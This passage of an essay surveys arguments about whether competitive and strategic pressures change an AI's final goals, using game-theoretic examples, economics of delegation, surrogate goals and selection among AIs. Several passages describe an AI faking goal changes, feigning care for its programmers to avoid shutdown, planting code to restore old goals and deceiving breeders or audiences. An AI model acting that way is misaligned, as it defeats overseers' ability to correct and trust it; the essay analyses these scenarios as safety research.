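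Promises create the same problem even without a scanner. An AI may need others to believe today that it will do something tomorrow. They know that it will do whatever best satisfies the utility function it has then, so it may have to change that function today to change what they expect.

Changing its goals helps an AI gain trust only if others can tell that the change is real. The AI could show them its code, or rewrite the code so that its goals are easier to read. If a group of AIs wanted to keep the rest of their programming secret, they could let a program inspect each of them and reveal only their utility functions. An AI's actions also reveal information about its goals. It could disguise those goals by acting against them, but every such action would make them harder to achieve.

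### The promise game

One of the paper's examples is a game between an AI and a woman called Alice, who can be nice or mean. Suppose the AI's payoff is 10 if she is nice and 2 if she is mean, and being nice lowers Alice's own payoff by 1. The AI promises her a reward for being nice, which would lower its payoff by 3 and raise hers by 3.

| Outcome | Alice gets | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is mean | 0 | 2 |
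| Alice is nice and the AI breaks its promise | −1 | 10 |
| Alice is nice and the AI pays the reward | 2 | 7 |

Alice and the AI both prefer the last row to the first. But once Alice has been nice, the AI gains nothing by paying and loses 3. Alice foresees this, so she is mean, and the AI gets 2.

Suppose that before the game the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 4. If Alice is nice, paying leaves the AI with 7 and cheating leaves it with 10 − 4 = 6, so it will pay. Alice can work this out too, so she is nice and the AI gets 7. Any penalty above 3 has the same effect, and the AI never incurs it. Measured by its old utility function, the AI has gained 5 by making itself honest.

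The AI could do still better with a threat. Suppose it can punish Alice for being mean, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and hers by 4. An ordinary AI wouldn't punish her, since by then it is too late to change what she did. But if the AI visibly gives itself a penalty above 1 for failing to carry out its threats, Alice has to choose between −1 for being nice and −4 for being mean. She chooses to be nice, and the AI gets 10 without giving her anything in return. So if Alice has no way to resist threats, a self-interested AI would rather make itself vengeful than honest.

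A reputation for honesty could replace some of these changes when the players meet repeatedly. But Miller and colleagues argue that an AI's ability to rewrite itself makes reputation less reliable. An AI that publicly cheated Alice could win back future partners by making itself honest afterwards, so it has less to lose by cheating her. An AI that could make itself honest but doesn't will also arouse suspicion. They compare such an AI to a person who, before a first date or a criminal trial, could cast a spell that would visibly compel her to tell the truth. If everyone knew she could cast it, they would trust her less for not doing so.

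### Lying, hard bargaining and blackmail

An AI would not always want to make itself honest. The paper describes an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI learns which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, and one who knows it is weak destroys it. An attacker who can't tell raids the surrounding fields, which does less damage than destroying the castle.

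If the AI can lie and the attacker knows this, its statements carry no information and the attacker always raids. If it cannot lie, it announces that the castle is strong whenever that is true. When the castle is weak, it can keep quiet, but the attacker will infer the weakness, because an AI with a strong castle would have said so. Suppose the AI loses D if the castle is destroyed and R if it is raided. The honest AI loses D when the castle is weak, which is half of the time, so it loses D/2 on average. The known liar loses R every time, so it does better if R is less than D/2. If D is 10, for example, the AI should stay able to lie when R is 3 and make itself honest when R is 6.

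Bargaining gives agents a reason to become stubborn. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would rather get nothing than accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, who prefers $20 to nothing. If both agents insist on $80, they both get nothing.

Whether an agent gains by being stubborn depends on how many others are stubborn. Suppose two flexible agents split the money evenly, and a share p of all agents insist on $80. An agent that insists gets 80(1 − p) on average, and a flexible one gets 50(1 − p) + 20p. Insisting is better as long as p is below 0.6. If agents keep switching to whichever does better, the population will settle at 60 percent insisters, where both kinds average $32, compared with $50 if every agent had stayed flexible.

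Agents may also commit themselves before they can see what others have done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and only afterwards find out that the other had done the same.

Blackmail gives both sides reasons to change their own goals. A blackmailer succeeds if its victim believes that it will do harm only if the victim refuses, and that it will certainly do so then. An AI could rewrite itself to make this true. A potential victim could make itself hate giving in, so nobody would gain by threatening it. But Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define. Someone who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95 does not.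 An AI that made itself averse to meeting any demand backed by a refusal could no longer buy coffee or pay an enemy to change sides.

They also suggest a way to benefit from enemies. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents could visibly change its utility function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to torment it, and the universe would contain more paperclips, which is what it originally wanted.

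Häggström's later reply to Müller and Cannon on intelligence gives a more brutal example, in which a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. If the captive refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive works out which answer leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. The ecosystems benefit only because the stronger AI happened to care about them, and an AI that cared about thumbtacks instead could have used the same ultimatum.

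### Managers who do not maximise profit

Economists have studied a closely related mechanism, called strategic delegation, since the 1980s, when John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, among others, asked what a firm's owner should want its manager to maximise. They found that an owner who cares only about profit may earn more of it with a manager who cares about something else.

Suppose that two firms sell the same product. When they produce Q units in total, the price is 40 − Q, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is

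(40 − q₁ − q₂ − 10) × q₁ = (30 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

Firm 1's profit is highest when q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is highest when q₂ = (30 − q₁)/2. If both maximise profit, each makes 10 units, the price is 20, and each firm earns 100.

Now firm 1's owner publicly gives its manager a different goal, with one quarter of the weight on profit and three quarters on revenue. Revenue ignores costs, so the manager acts as if each unit cost only 2.5 and chooses q₁ = (37.5 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 still maximises profit, but it produces less because it expects firm 1 to produce more. Firm 1 makes 15 units and firm 2 makes 7.5, at a price of 17.5. Firm 1 earns a profit of 7.5 × 15 = 112.5, and firm 2 earns 56.25.

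As in the riddle about π and π′, the owner can't just keep a profit-seeking manager and announce an output of 15. If firm 2 believed the announcement and made 7.5 units, firm 1's most profitable output would be 11.25, which would earn about 127. Firm 2 can see that a profit-seeker would cut back, so it doesn't believe the announcement, but it does believe a manager who really wants revenue.

Firm 2's owner can do the same. When both do, the best goal for each manager, given the other's, puts two fifths of the weight on profit and three fifths on revenue. Each firm makes 12 units, the price falls to 16, and each earns 6 × 12 = 72. Neither owner gains by switching back alone to a manager who seeks only profit, because that owner's firm would then earn only 64.

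Strategic goal change made the AI in the promise game more honest, but it makes these two firms more aggressive and leaves them both poorer. The goals worth adopting depend on the game, so strategic goal change has no general tendency to produce cooperative agents.

Delegation also differs from self-modification because the owners still want profit and can write a new contract when the old one stops being profitable. When an AI rewrites its own utility function, nobody is left who wants what it used to want.

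### Keeping agreements without a new goal

An agent may be able to win trust by changing how it makes decisions, without changing its goals. The philosopher David Gauthier argued for this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever best serves their goals at that moment, with constrained maximisers, who keep mutually beneficial agreements with anyone they expect to do the same.

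Constrained maximisers benefit from constraint only if they can recognise one another. In the steel game, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection is worth 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it wrongly trusts the other with probability q.

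Compared with mutual defection, a constrained maximiser gains 2 whenever it cooperates with another and loses 1 whenever a straightforward maximiser fools it. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 each time it fools someone. Constraint therefore pays if

2rp − (1 − r)q > 4rq.

If half of the population is constrained, p has to be more than 2.5 times q, and if only a tenth is, more than 6.5 times. Gauthier's agents thus need something like the third condition of Miller and colleagues. Others must be able to see, at least roughly, what kind of agent they are dealing with.

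Critics of Gauthier ask why a rational agent would keep an agreement once breaking it would serve its goals better. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to be disposed to keep agreements, it is rational to act on that disposition. Miller and colleagues can avoid this dispute because their AI, once modified, wants to keep its word.

Computer programs may have an easier way to constrain themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites an old example by the economist Preston McAfee. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other program's code. McAfee's program cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting a different program. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could both use this program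 without caring any more about each other's products.

The choice of decision theory may matter too. Häggström notes that his kidnapped AI would give in under both of the classical theories, causal and evidential decision theory. It apparently wouldn't under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory that roughly tells an agent to choose as if its choice also determined what others predict it will do. An agent known to reason this way would refuse, and a kidnapper who foresaw the refusal would have less reason to issue the ultimatum. Bostrom makes a related point about an agent that considers becoming altruistic because its choice would be evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had the altruistic goal.

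These alternatives weaken the case against strong orthogonality. The promise game shows that an AI can gain by becoming trustworthy, but it needs to change its final goal only if it has no other way to bind itself. That case is strongest when others insist on inspecting the AI's goals, or when its code is so complicated that they can predict its behavior only from its goals.

### Surrogate goals

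Some researchers want to use deliberate goal change to make threats less harmful. Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposed that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its utility function, in the hope that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead of its original ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld and to Baumann's post, which named it.

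*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An AI agent runs Bob's business. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has made his agent care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs it the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

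A more general version of this idea is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates it with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default the commissions would use armed forces, and if both demanded the desert, the countries would fight a devastating war. The countries could instead instruct the commissions to send only their leaders, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

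| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs by default | Payoffs the commissions act on under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| The first demands, the second refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| The first refrains, the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers either way, so they should make the same choices, but a harmless dispute replaces the war. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and each country gets 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise this to 0.75 + 4/16 = 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that they can only gain. However, each country must make its instructions conditional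 on the other's, because otherwise an armed country would face an unarmed one and get 5, while the unarmed country got −5.

Even when all sides would gain from such a change, each may worry that agreeing to it will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that first check whether their default choices would lead to a wasteful outcome and, if so, try to renegotiate. They prove that each player will want to use such a program if players don't expect others to punish them for it and prefer to renegotiate when otherwise indifferent. Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. Suppose two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting and each insists on its own principal's favourite time, so no meeting takes place. If both are willing to renegotiate, they can fall back on a third time that both consider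 better than not meeting.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes remaining problems. If conflict becomes less harmful, agents may make higher demands, and others may then refuse to take part. Agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem. The agenda warns that a strict ban on AIs changing their values without human approval could backfire, because an AI that could not consult humans would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. It suggests an exception for such cases. Any exception would have to be narrow, since an AI with worse motives could also describe its change of values as a surrogate goal.

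Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether the models gave in to both equally often. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on its own responses to ordinary threats worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original.

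The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. The last step uses the ordinary model, whose goals are unchanged, so the system acts as if it had a new goal without adopting one. The experiment measured how the models respond to threats. It did not test whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal, which is necessary for the method to deflect threats. Designing a surrogate goal that will draw threats is also hard, according to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, because at least one side usually doesn't know exactly how attractive the various threats are.

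Surrogate goals are hard to reconcile with the hope that strategic pressure will make agents' values converge. An agent adopts a surrogate goal precisely because it doesn't matter to anybody, and the goal can concern almost any act that is harmless and uses up resources.

### How much the argument shows

An AI in the promise game ends up with its old utility function plus a penalty for breaking promises. An AI that started out wanting thumbtacks or digits of pi could add the same penalty for the same reason. This environment therefore excludes agents that don't mind breaking promises, but it allows nearly as many final goals as before. To refute strong orthogonality, an environment would have to drive agents towards a small set of goals. Miller and colleagues think that extremely intense competition might do this.

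They count goal changes against strong orthogonality as well as goal preservation, because whether an AI makes the change usually depends on how intelligent it is. A more intelligent AI will understand game theory better and see more opportunities to gain from a change. But greater intelligence can also make a change less likely. Their paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are considering switching it off. It would rather pretend to care about them than really do so, but calculates that, at its current level of intelligence, they would be too likely to catch it. A more intelligent AI might have got away with pretending and kept its original goal.

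An AI always has a reason to fake a change of goals, because a real change will sometimes lead it to do things that are worse by its old standard. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI might also sincerely change its goals but arrange for the change to be temporary, for example by hiding a virus near its own code that later restores the old utility function. Once its goals have changed, it would no longer want to change back, so it has a reason to search itself for viruses that its earlier self may have planted. The effort of this search and other agents' fear of a reversal make changing goals less worthwhile.

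Even permanent and sincere changes can lead to disaster by the standard of the original goal. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 paperclips on its own. An alliance with a thumbtack maximiser would produce 150 paperclips and 150 thumbtacks, so the two AIs ally and adopt a utility function that weights each product by half. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 40 of each product, worth 40 by their shared utility function, while giving in would lead to 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips, worth 200, so they give in. Each change was an improvement by the goal the AI had at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

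The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by adding a clause to its new utility function that forbids any further change that would be worse by the original function. It would then never give up its original goal completely. But the more an AI's past goals influence its future ones, the less its partners can rely on its present goals. The thumbtack maximiser wants an ally that will keep valuing thumbtacks. Alliances also tend to preserve goals overall, since the thumbtack maximiser starts to care about paperclips when the paperclip maximiser starts to care about thumbtacks.

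Miller and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't apply to an AI so powerful that it doesn't need anyone's trust. Many accounts of catastrophe involve such an AI.

The story suggests one way that goal change could protect humans. To reassure its programmers, the AI first gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later devotes a third of its utility function to the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. An AI that had cooperated only for instrumental reasons would have turned on them. But this outcome arises because the AI needed its programmers' trust while they could still switch it off and had a good chance of catching it in a lie.

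## Competition among many agents

The AI in the promise game adds one penalty to its utility function and otherwise keeps its goal. Miller and colleagues argue that fiercer competition could lead an AI to give up nearly all of its original goal. If many AIs compete for the same resources, and each can gain a little more by giving up a little of its original goal, the survivors may end up with almost the same utility function whatever goals they started with. This would be a serious problem for strong orthogonality, because intelligent agents in such an environment could not keep most of the goals they might begin with.

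### Giving up a goal to survive

Miller and colleagues define a hyper-competitive environment by four conditions:

1. Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours will die.
3. Every AI has access to the same technology.
4. The AIs do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

In this model, each AI meets a randomly chosen partner every day and plays a game that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. The two can reliably cooperate only if each shows, through its utility function, that it will cooperate as long as the other does. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents in such ways, which leaves 1 − p for other goals, such as making paperclips. The model assumes that an AI with a higher p gets more resources. People choose allies on similar grounds. If loyalty to friends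 makes up 50 percent of what Bill cares about and 51 percent of what Cindy cares about, then Cindy is the better ally, other things being equal.

Suppose every AI starts with p = 0.5 and earns just enough to live. One of them raises its p to 0.51 and takes a slightly larger share of a fixed supply. The others now get less than they need, so they have to raise their p too or die. The same thing happens at every later step, so p climbs towards 1.

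One of the paper's authors teaches this logic with a story about Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. A starving city asks him for help. He destroys its remaining food and offers to free 70 percent of the inhabitants from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. If the winners were much better off than dead, some of the losers would have hurt themselves more to take their places. Nearly everyone therefore either accepts starvation or mutilates themselves until life is barely better than death. Firms under perfect competition earn no economic profit in the long run for the same reason.

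Even a goal that keeps only a small weight in an agent's utility function can matter a great deal. The story that opens the paper ends with the former paperclip maximiser competing against thousands of equals across the universe. By then, paperclips have only a small weight in its utility function, but the resources it devotes to them could have given trillions of humans long and happy lives.

### What could stop the convergence

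The AIs could agree on a maximum value of p, just as the people of the city could agree to limit their self-mutilation. Each would worry that the others were cheating, though cheating would be easier to detect than in many prisoner's dilemmas because this kind of competition only arises if AIs can partly see one another's goals. But an AI that had promised to keep half its weight on paperclips might secretly reduce it and reveal the change only to a neighbour it wanted to impress. Miller and colleagues leave open whether the AIs would keep such an agreement.

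A lasting technological lead would also protect an AI's original goal, since the leader could waste some resources and still stay ahead. The lead would disappear if there is a limit to what anyone can discover and all the AIs eventually reach it.

There may also be no single best goal to converge on. One utility function might work best near a black hole and another in the empty space between galaxies. The best goal might also depend on the other agents' goals. Miller and colleagues give the example of Aggressive and Passive AIs, which biologists would recognise as the hawk–dove game. Suppose two AIs dispute a prize worth 4. Two passive AIs split it, while an aggressive AI facing a passive one takes all of it. Two aggressive AIs fight, and each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average.

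| | Against an aggressive AI | Against a passive AI |
|---|---|---|
| **An aggressive AI gets** | −3 | 4 |
| **A passive AI gets** | 0 | 2 |

If a fraction a of the population is aggressive, an aggressive AI averages −3a + 4(1 − a) and a passive one averages 2(1 − a). The two are equal when a = 0.4. Aggressive AIs do better and spread when their share is below 40 percent, and passive AIs do when it is above, so the population settles at 40 percent aggressive and competition in this game preserves two different goals indefinitely. Both types then average 1.2, although everyone would get 2 if all were passive.

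Convergence could undermine itself, because AIs that came to share a goal such as making paperclips would find it easier to cooperate, which would violate the fourth condition. If each instead came to value its own survival, their utility functions would be similar but their interests would still conflict. Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is "merely a possibility". They also expect that a former paperclip maximiser would rarely give up paperclips completely, because it would probably have protected them with a clause like the one in the thumbtack example.

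Competition also may not have to act on goals at all. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while an equally large rival spends some of its resources on paperclips and grows by 9 percent. After a century the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after a thousand years more than 9,000 times. But a patient paperclip maximiser would also reinvest everything, and make its paperclips once it had no rivals left to fear. This kind of competition eliminates impatient agents, whatever their goals. The model with p avoids this objection only because it assumes that AIs inspect one another's goals and reward one another according to what they find.

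### When others can see what an agent wants

Economists have worked out how much that assumption matters. In their models of evolving preferences, agents do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, an agent might care about fairness, but only its income affects how many others come to share its preferences.

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game of a broad class, some degree of almost any kind of bias, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, benefits the player who has it. Selection therefore does not leave a population of agents who care only about their actual payoffs.

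The two competing firms from the previous section show why. When both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100. Suppose one manager has a slight taste for high output and makes 10.2 units. If the rival did not react, the firm would lose only 0.04, because profit changes very little near its maximum. But a rival who knows about the manager's taste will cut its own output to 9.9. This raises the price by 0.1, which earns the firm an extra 1.02 on its 10.2 units. A small bias generally has a negligible direct effect on a player's own payoff, but its effect on other players' behaviour is usually not negligible.

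If the manager's taste is secret, the rival has no reason to cut its output, and the taste only hurts the firm. Heifetz and colleagues assume in their main results that players see each other's preferences perfectly. They also give one example in which biases survive even though players see preferences imperfectly, but they offer no general result for that case.

The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared the two extremes in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They found that if randomly matched players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the underlying game, so the players behave as if they cared only about their actual payoffs. In the steel game, a stable outcome would therefore require players to cooperate when they can see each other's goals and to defect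 when they can't.

Visibility matters because it lets mutants recognise one another. A few mutants in a population of defectors could then cooperate among themselves while defecting against everyone else, and so do better than the rest. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* uses such mutants to challenge the claim that biased preferences survive evolution. But it adds that the mutants' strategies may be harder to learn and carry out, which could allow biased preferences to survive after all.

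These results give only limited support to convergence. When agents can see each other's goals, those goals can affect which agents survive, but the useful bias varies with the game, and an agent could combine it with many other final goals. When goals are hidden, selection acts only on behaviour, and a patient paperclip maximiser can imitate the behaviour that selection favours.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) points out that designers can partly choose how visible an AI's preferences are. Chassang simulated an economy in which AI agents grow hops or barley, trade to brew beer, and divide the beer between giving it to humans and expanding their own farms. Each agent follows a short written constitution that its trading partners can read. An agent that keeps all its beer is twice as likely to acquire a new farm as an equally productive one that gives half away. Agents with a simple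 rule to share with humans soon lost ground to selfish ones.

Agents that refused to trade with selfish agents preserved sharing for longer. But an agent that shares and trades with anybody does just as well while everyone shares, and once these lenient agents are common, selfish agents can find partners. Adding a rule against trading with lenient agents leaves the same weakness, because nobody enforces the last rule added. A recursive rule, which excludes any agent that lacks the same rule, solves this problem. However, its followers refuse almost every trade once they are in a minority, and in the simulation sharing collapsed especially steeply when selfish agents had already become established.

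The best performers were pragmatic agents that shared with humans and excluded others only when they formed a large majority. This strategy kept sharing at a higher level and for longer than the alternatives did. Chassang notes that AIs face a harder problem than human communities that punish cheats. A tribe that enforces cooperation benefits from it as a group, but sending beer to humans doesn't help the AI population grow.

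### Survival and intelligence as final goals

The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Miller and colleagues. He believes the instrumental goals that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only real goals. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's claim that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land's reason is that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones.

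Pollack finds this history plausible for human values such as loyalty and love, which helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But he replies that Land cannot know that no higher purposes exist outside nature. A critic can also resist Land's conclusion without appealing to higher purposes. If people first loved their partners because it helped them reproduce, and now love them for their own sake, then love has become a final goal. Couples who use contraception act on that goal without reproducing. Land's history thus shows that final goals can become independent of the drives that produced them.

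*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* offers a mechanism for Land's conclusion. Among competing AIs, one without the overhead of making useless paperclips would gradually displace the others. An AI's initial goal is therefore unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, and any small disturbance will eventually upset it. But a patient paperclip maximiser would avoid most of this overhead by delaying paperclip production.

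A later essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that continuing to want paperclips puts an AI at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics changes, the AI has to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake don't have to do either, and in a close race that could be enough for them to win. The essay predicts that the winners' goals will centre on becoming more intelligent, not on human morality or paperclips.

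This is a better argument than Land's, but the essay does not estimate how much effort it takes to keep track of a fixed goal. A mind that can model a whole economy may need very little to keep track of what a paperclip is. An AI that values intelligence also needs a concept of intelligence that survives changes in its theories. More intelligent agents do not always win, either. One commenter on the essay pointed to the success of ants and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly copied agents might outcompete very intelligent ones. The essay says that its argument would be wrong if agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents optimising for intelligence in complex environments.

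### Natural selection or domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies natural selection to the AI industry. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members differ, pass on some of their features, and survive or spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many kinds and copy the ones that succeed. Hendrycks adds the premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

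Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, and another instructs its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI has every option the first has and more. It may seldom break the law, but it will do better than the first whenever breaking the law is profitable and safe. Companies and governments that insist on stricter rules or closer supervision will tend to lose to those that don't, so Hendrycks thinks a few responsible developers would not solve the problem. AI generations might also pass in minutes, which would leave much less time to correct mistakes than biological evolution allows.

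If this argument is right, the predictive version of the orthogonality thesis is false, because the AIs that gain the most influence will tend to have a certain kind of goal. That kind of goal is dangerous, so the failure of the predictive version would strengthen the case for expecting catastrophe.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but object that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many docile, obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome of selection depends on who or what selects, and Hendrycks's second premise is about blind selection in the wild. At present, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations.

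Hendrycks could answer that market competition leads to results that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became much safer despite commercial and national rivalry. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators demanded them, and failures hurt airlines financially. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed security failings that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. But they argue that people can shape things they don't fully understand, as breeders did when they improved crops and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA.

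A "domesticated" AI, in their sense, can still be dangerous. An army could breed lethal AIs, just as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human control.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees with them and expects selection for usefulness to make AI submissive. On this view, the main danger is that AI will flatter people and confirm their unrealistic beliefs. But what pleases customers can also harm them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The experiment shows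 that selection by human approval can favour deception, though it doesn't show that the models acquired selfish final goals.

People may also lose their role as breeders. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) studies AIs that benefit from serving humans because they depend on humans to restore them. This incentive weakens if a growing AI population must share limited human help. The incentive also depends on people directing their help to the AIs that serve them well. If everyone benefits equally when some people make this effort, each person does better by leaving it to others.

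AIs might also influence each other without reproducing. Chassang discusses a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents departed from their instructions. The official reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. Chassang thinks it plausible that ideas spread instead, with deviant agents using message boards and visible successes to persuade others. Human control over which AIs get built would not prevent this kind of selection.

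Boudry and Friederich make the stronger case about current AI development, but they answer only one argument for dangerous AI and set instrumental convergence aside. They also say that explaining an AI's selfishness by its ability to deceive its breeders is circular, because it would already have to be selfish to deceive them about its selfishness. But a paperclip maximiser could deceive its breeders without a selfish instinct inherited from generations of competition. It would hide its goal because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips.

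### One dominant AI or many

Most of these arguments assume that many AIs of similar power will exist. Bostrom argues that an AI improving itself fast enough could gain a decisive advantage over all rivals and form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. Such an AI would not have to sacrifice its goal to win anyone's trust.

The speed of progress partly determines which of the two happens. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Leads shrink when each improvement is harder to find than the last, or when companies copy each other's ideas, which Boudry and Friederich expect to be especially common in AI.

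*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this possibility as "the real crux", since an AI with a stupid goal would only have to win once. It argues that a ruler of the universe would still need great intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. This is true, but a paperclip maximiser has good reason to do all of this for the sake of paperclips. Selection needs competitors with different goals, and a singleton could prevent them from arising, for instance by checking every copy of itself for errors.

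Boudry and Friederich, who are optimistic about blind selection, ask why superintelligent AIs would submit to bumbling, unguided evolution when they could plan their own development. But AIs that control their own development can also use that control to protect whatever goals they already have, which is less welcome. And if a singleton emerged only after a long period of competition, it would keep the goals that had helped it win.

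Neither a singleton nor hyper-competition makes human welfare a likely final goal. A singleton could keep almost any goal, as weak orthogonality allows. Hyper-competition would count against strong orthogonality, but it would favour the goals of surviving and influencing other AIs. If humans had little power to help or harm these AIs, caring about humans would give the AIs no advantage.

The story by Miller and colleagues ends with almost every AI in the universe giving a little weight to humanity. The AIs gain each other's trust by adopting a bit of everyone else's concerns, and one of them cares about humans because its programmers could once have switched it off.

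## When an AI with alien goals would trade with humans

The programmers in that story survive because one AI came to care about them. Other writers look for safety in the AI's self-interest. They grant that a superintelligence could want nothing but paperclips and keep that goal forever, but argue that it might still leave humans alive, and even pay them, if they were more useful to it alive than dead. They dispute only the conclusion that such an AI would lead to catastrophe.

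Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works through four situations, each worse for humans than the one before. In all of them, a superintelligence gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the AI has to buy it or steal it.

### Sanctions and rivals

In the mildest situation, a human government can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and chooses to trade or steal. If it steals, the humans either put up with the theft or use resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by capping its electricity. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are illustrative but preserve the AI's ranking of the outcomes.

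| What happens | The AI gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 6 | 4 |
| The AI steals and humans do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| The AI steals and humans punish it | −5 | −3 |

One solves such a game backwards, starting from the last move. After a theft, the humans punish, because punishing leaves them with −3 and accepting the loss leaves them with −8. The AI foresees this and trades, because it gets 6 from trading and −5 from a punished theft. If punishing left the humans with −12 instead of −3, they would accept the loss of 8, and the AI would steal.

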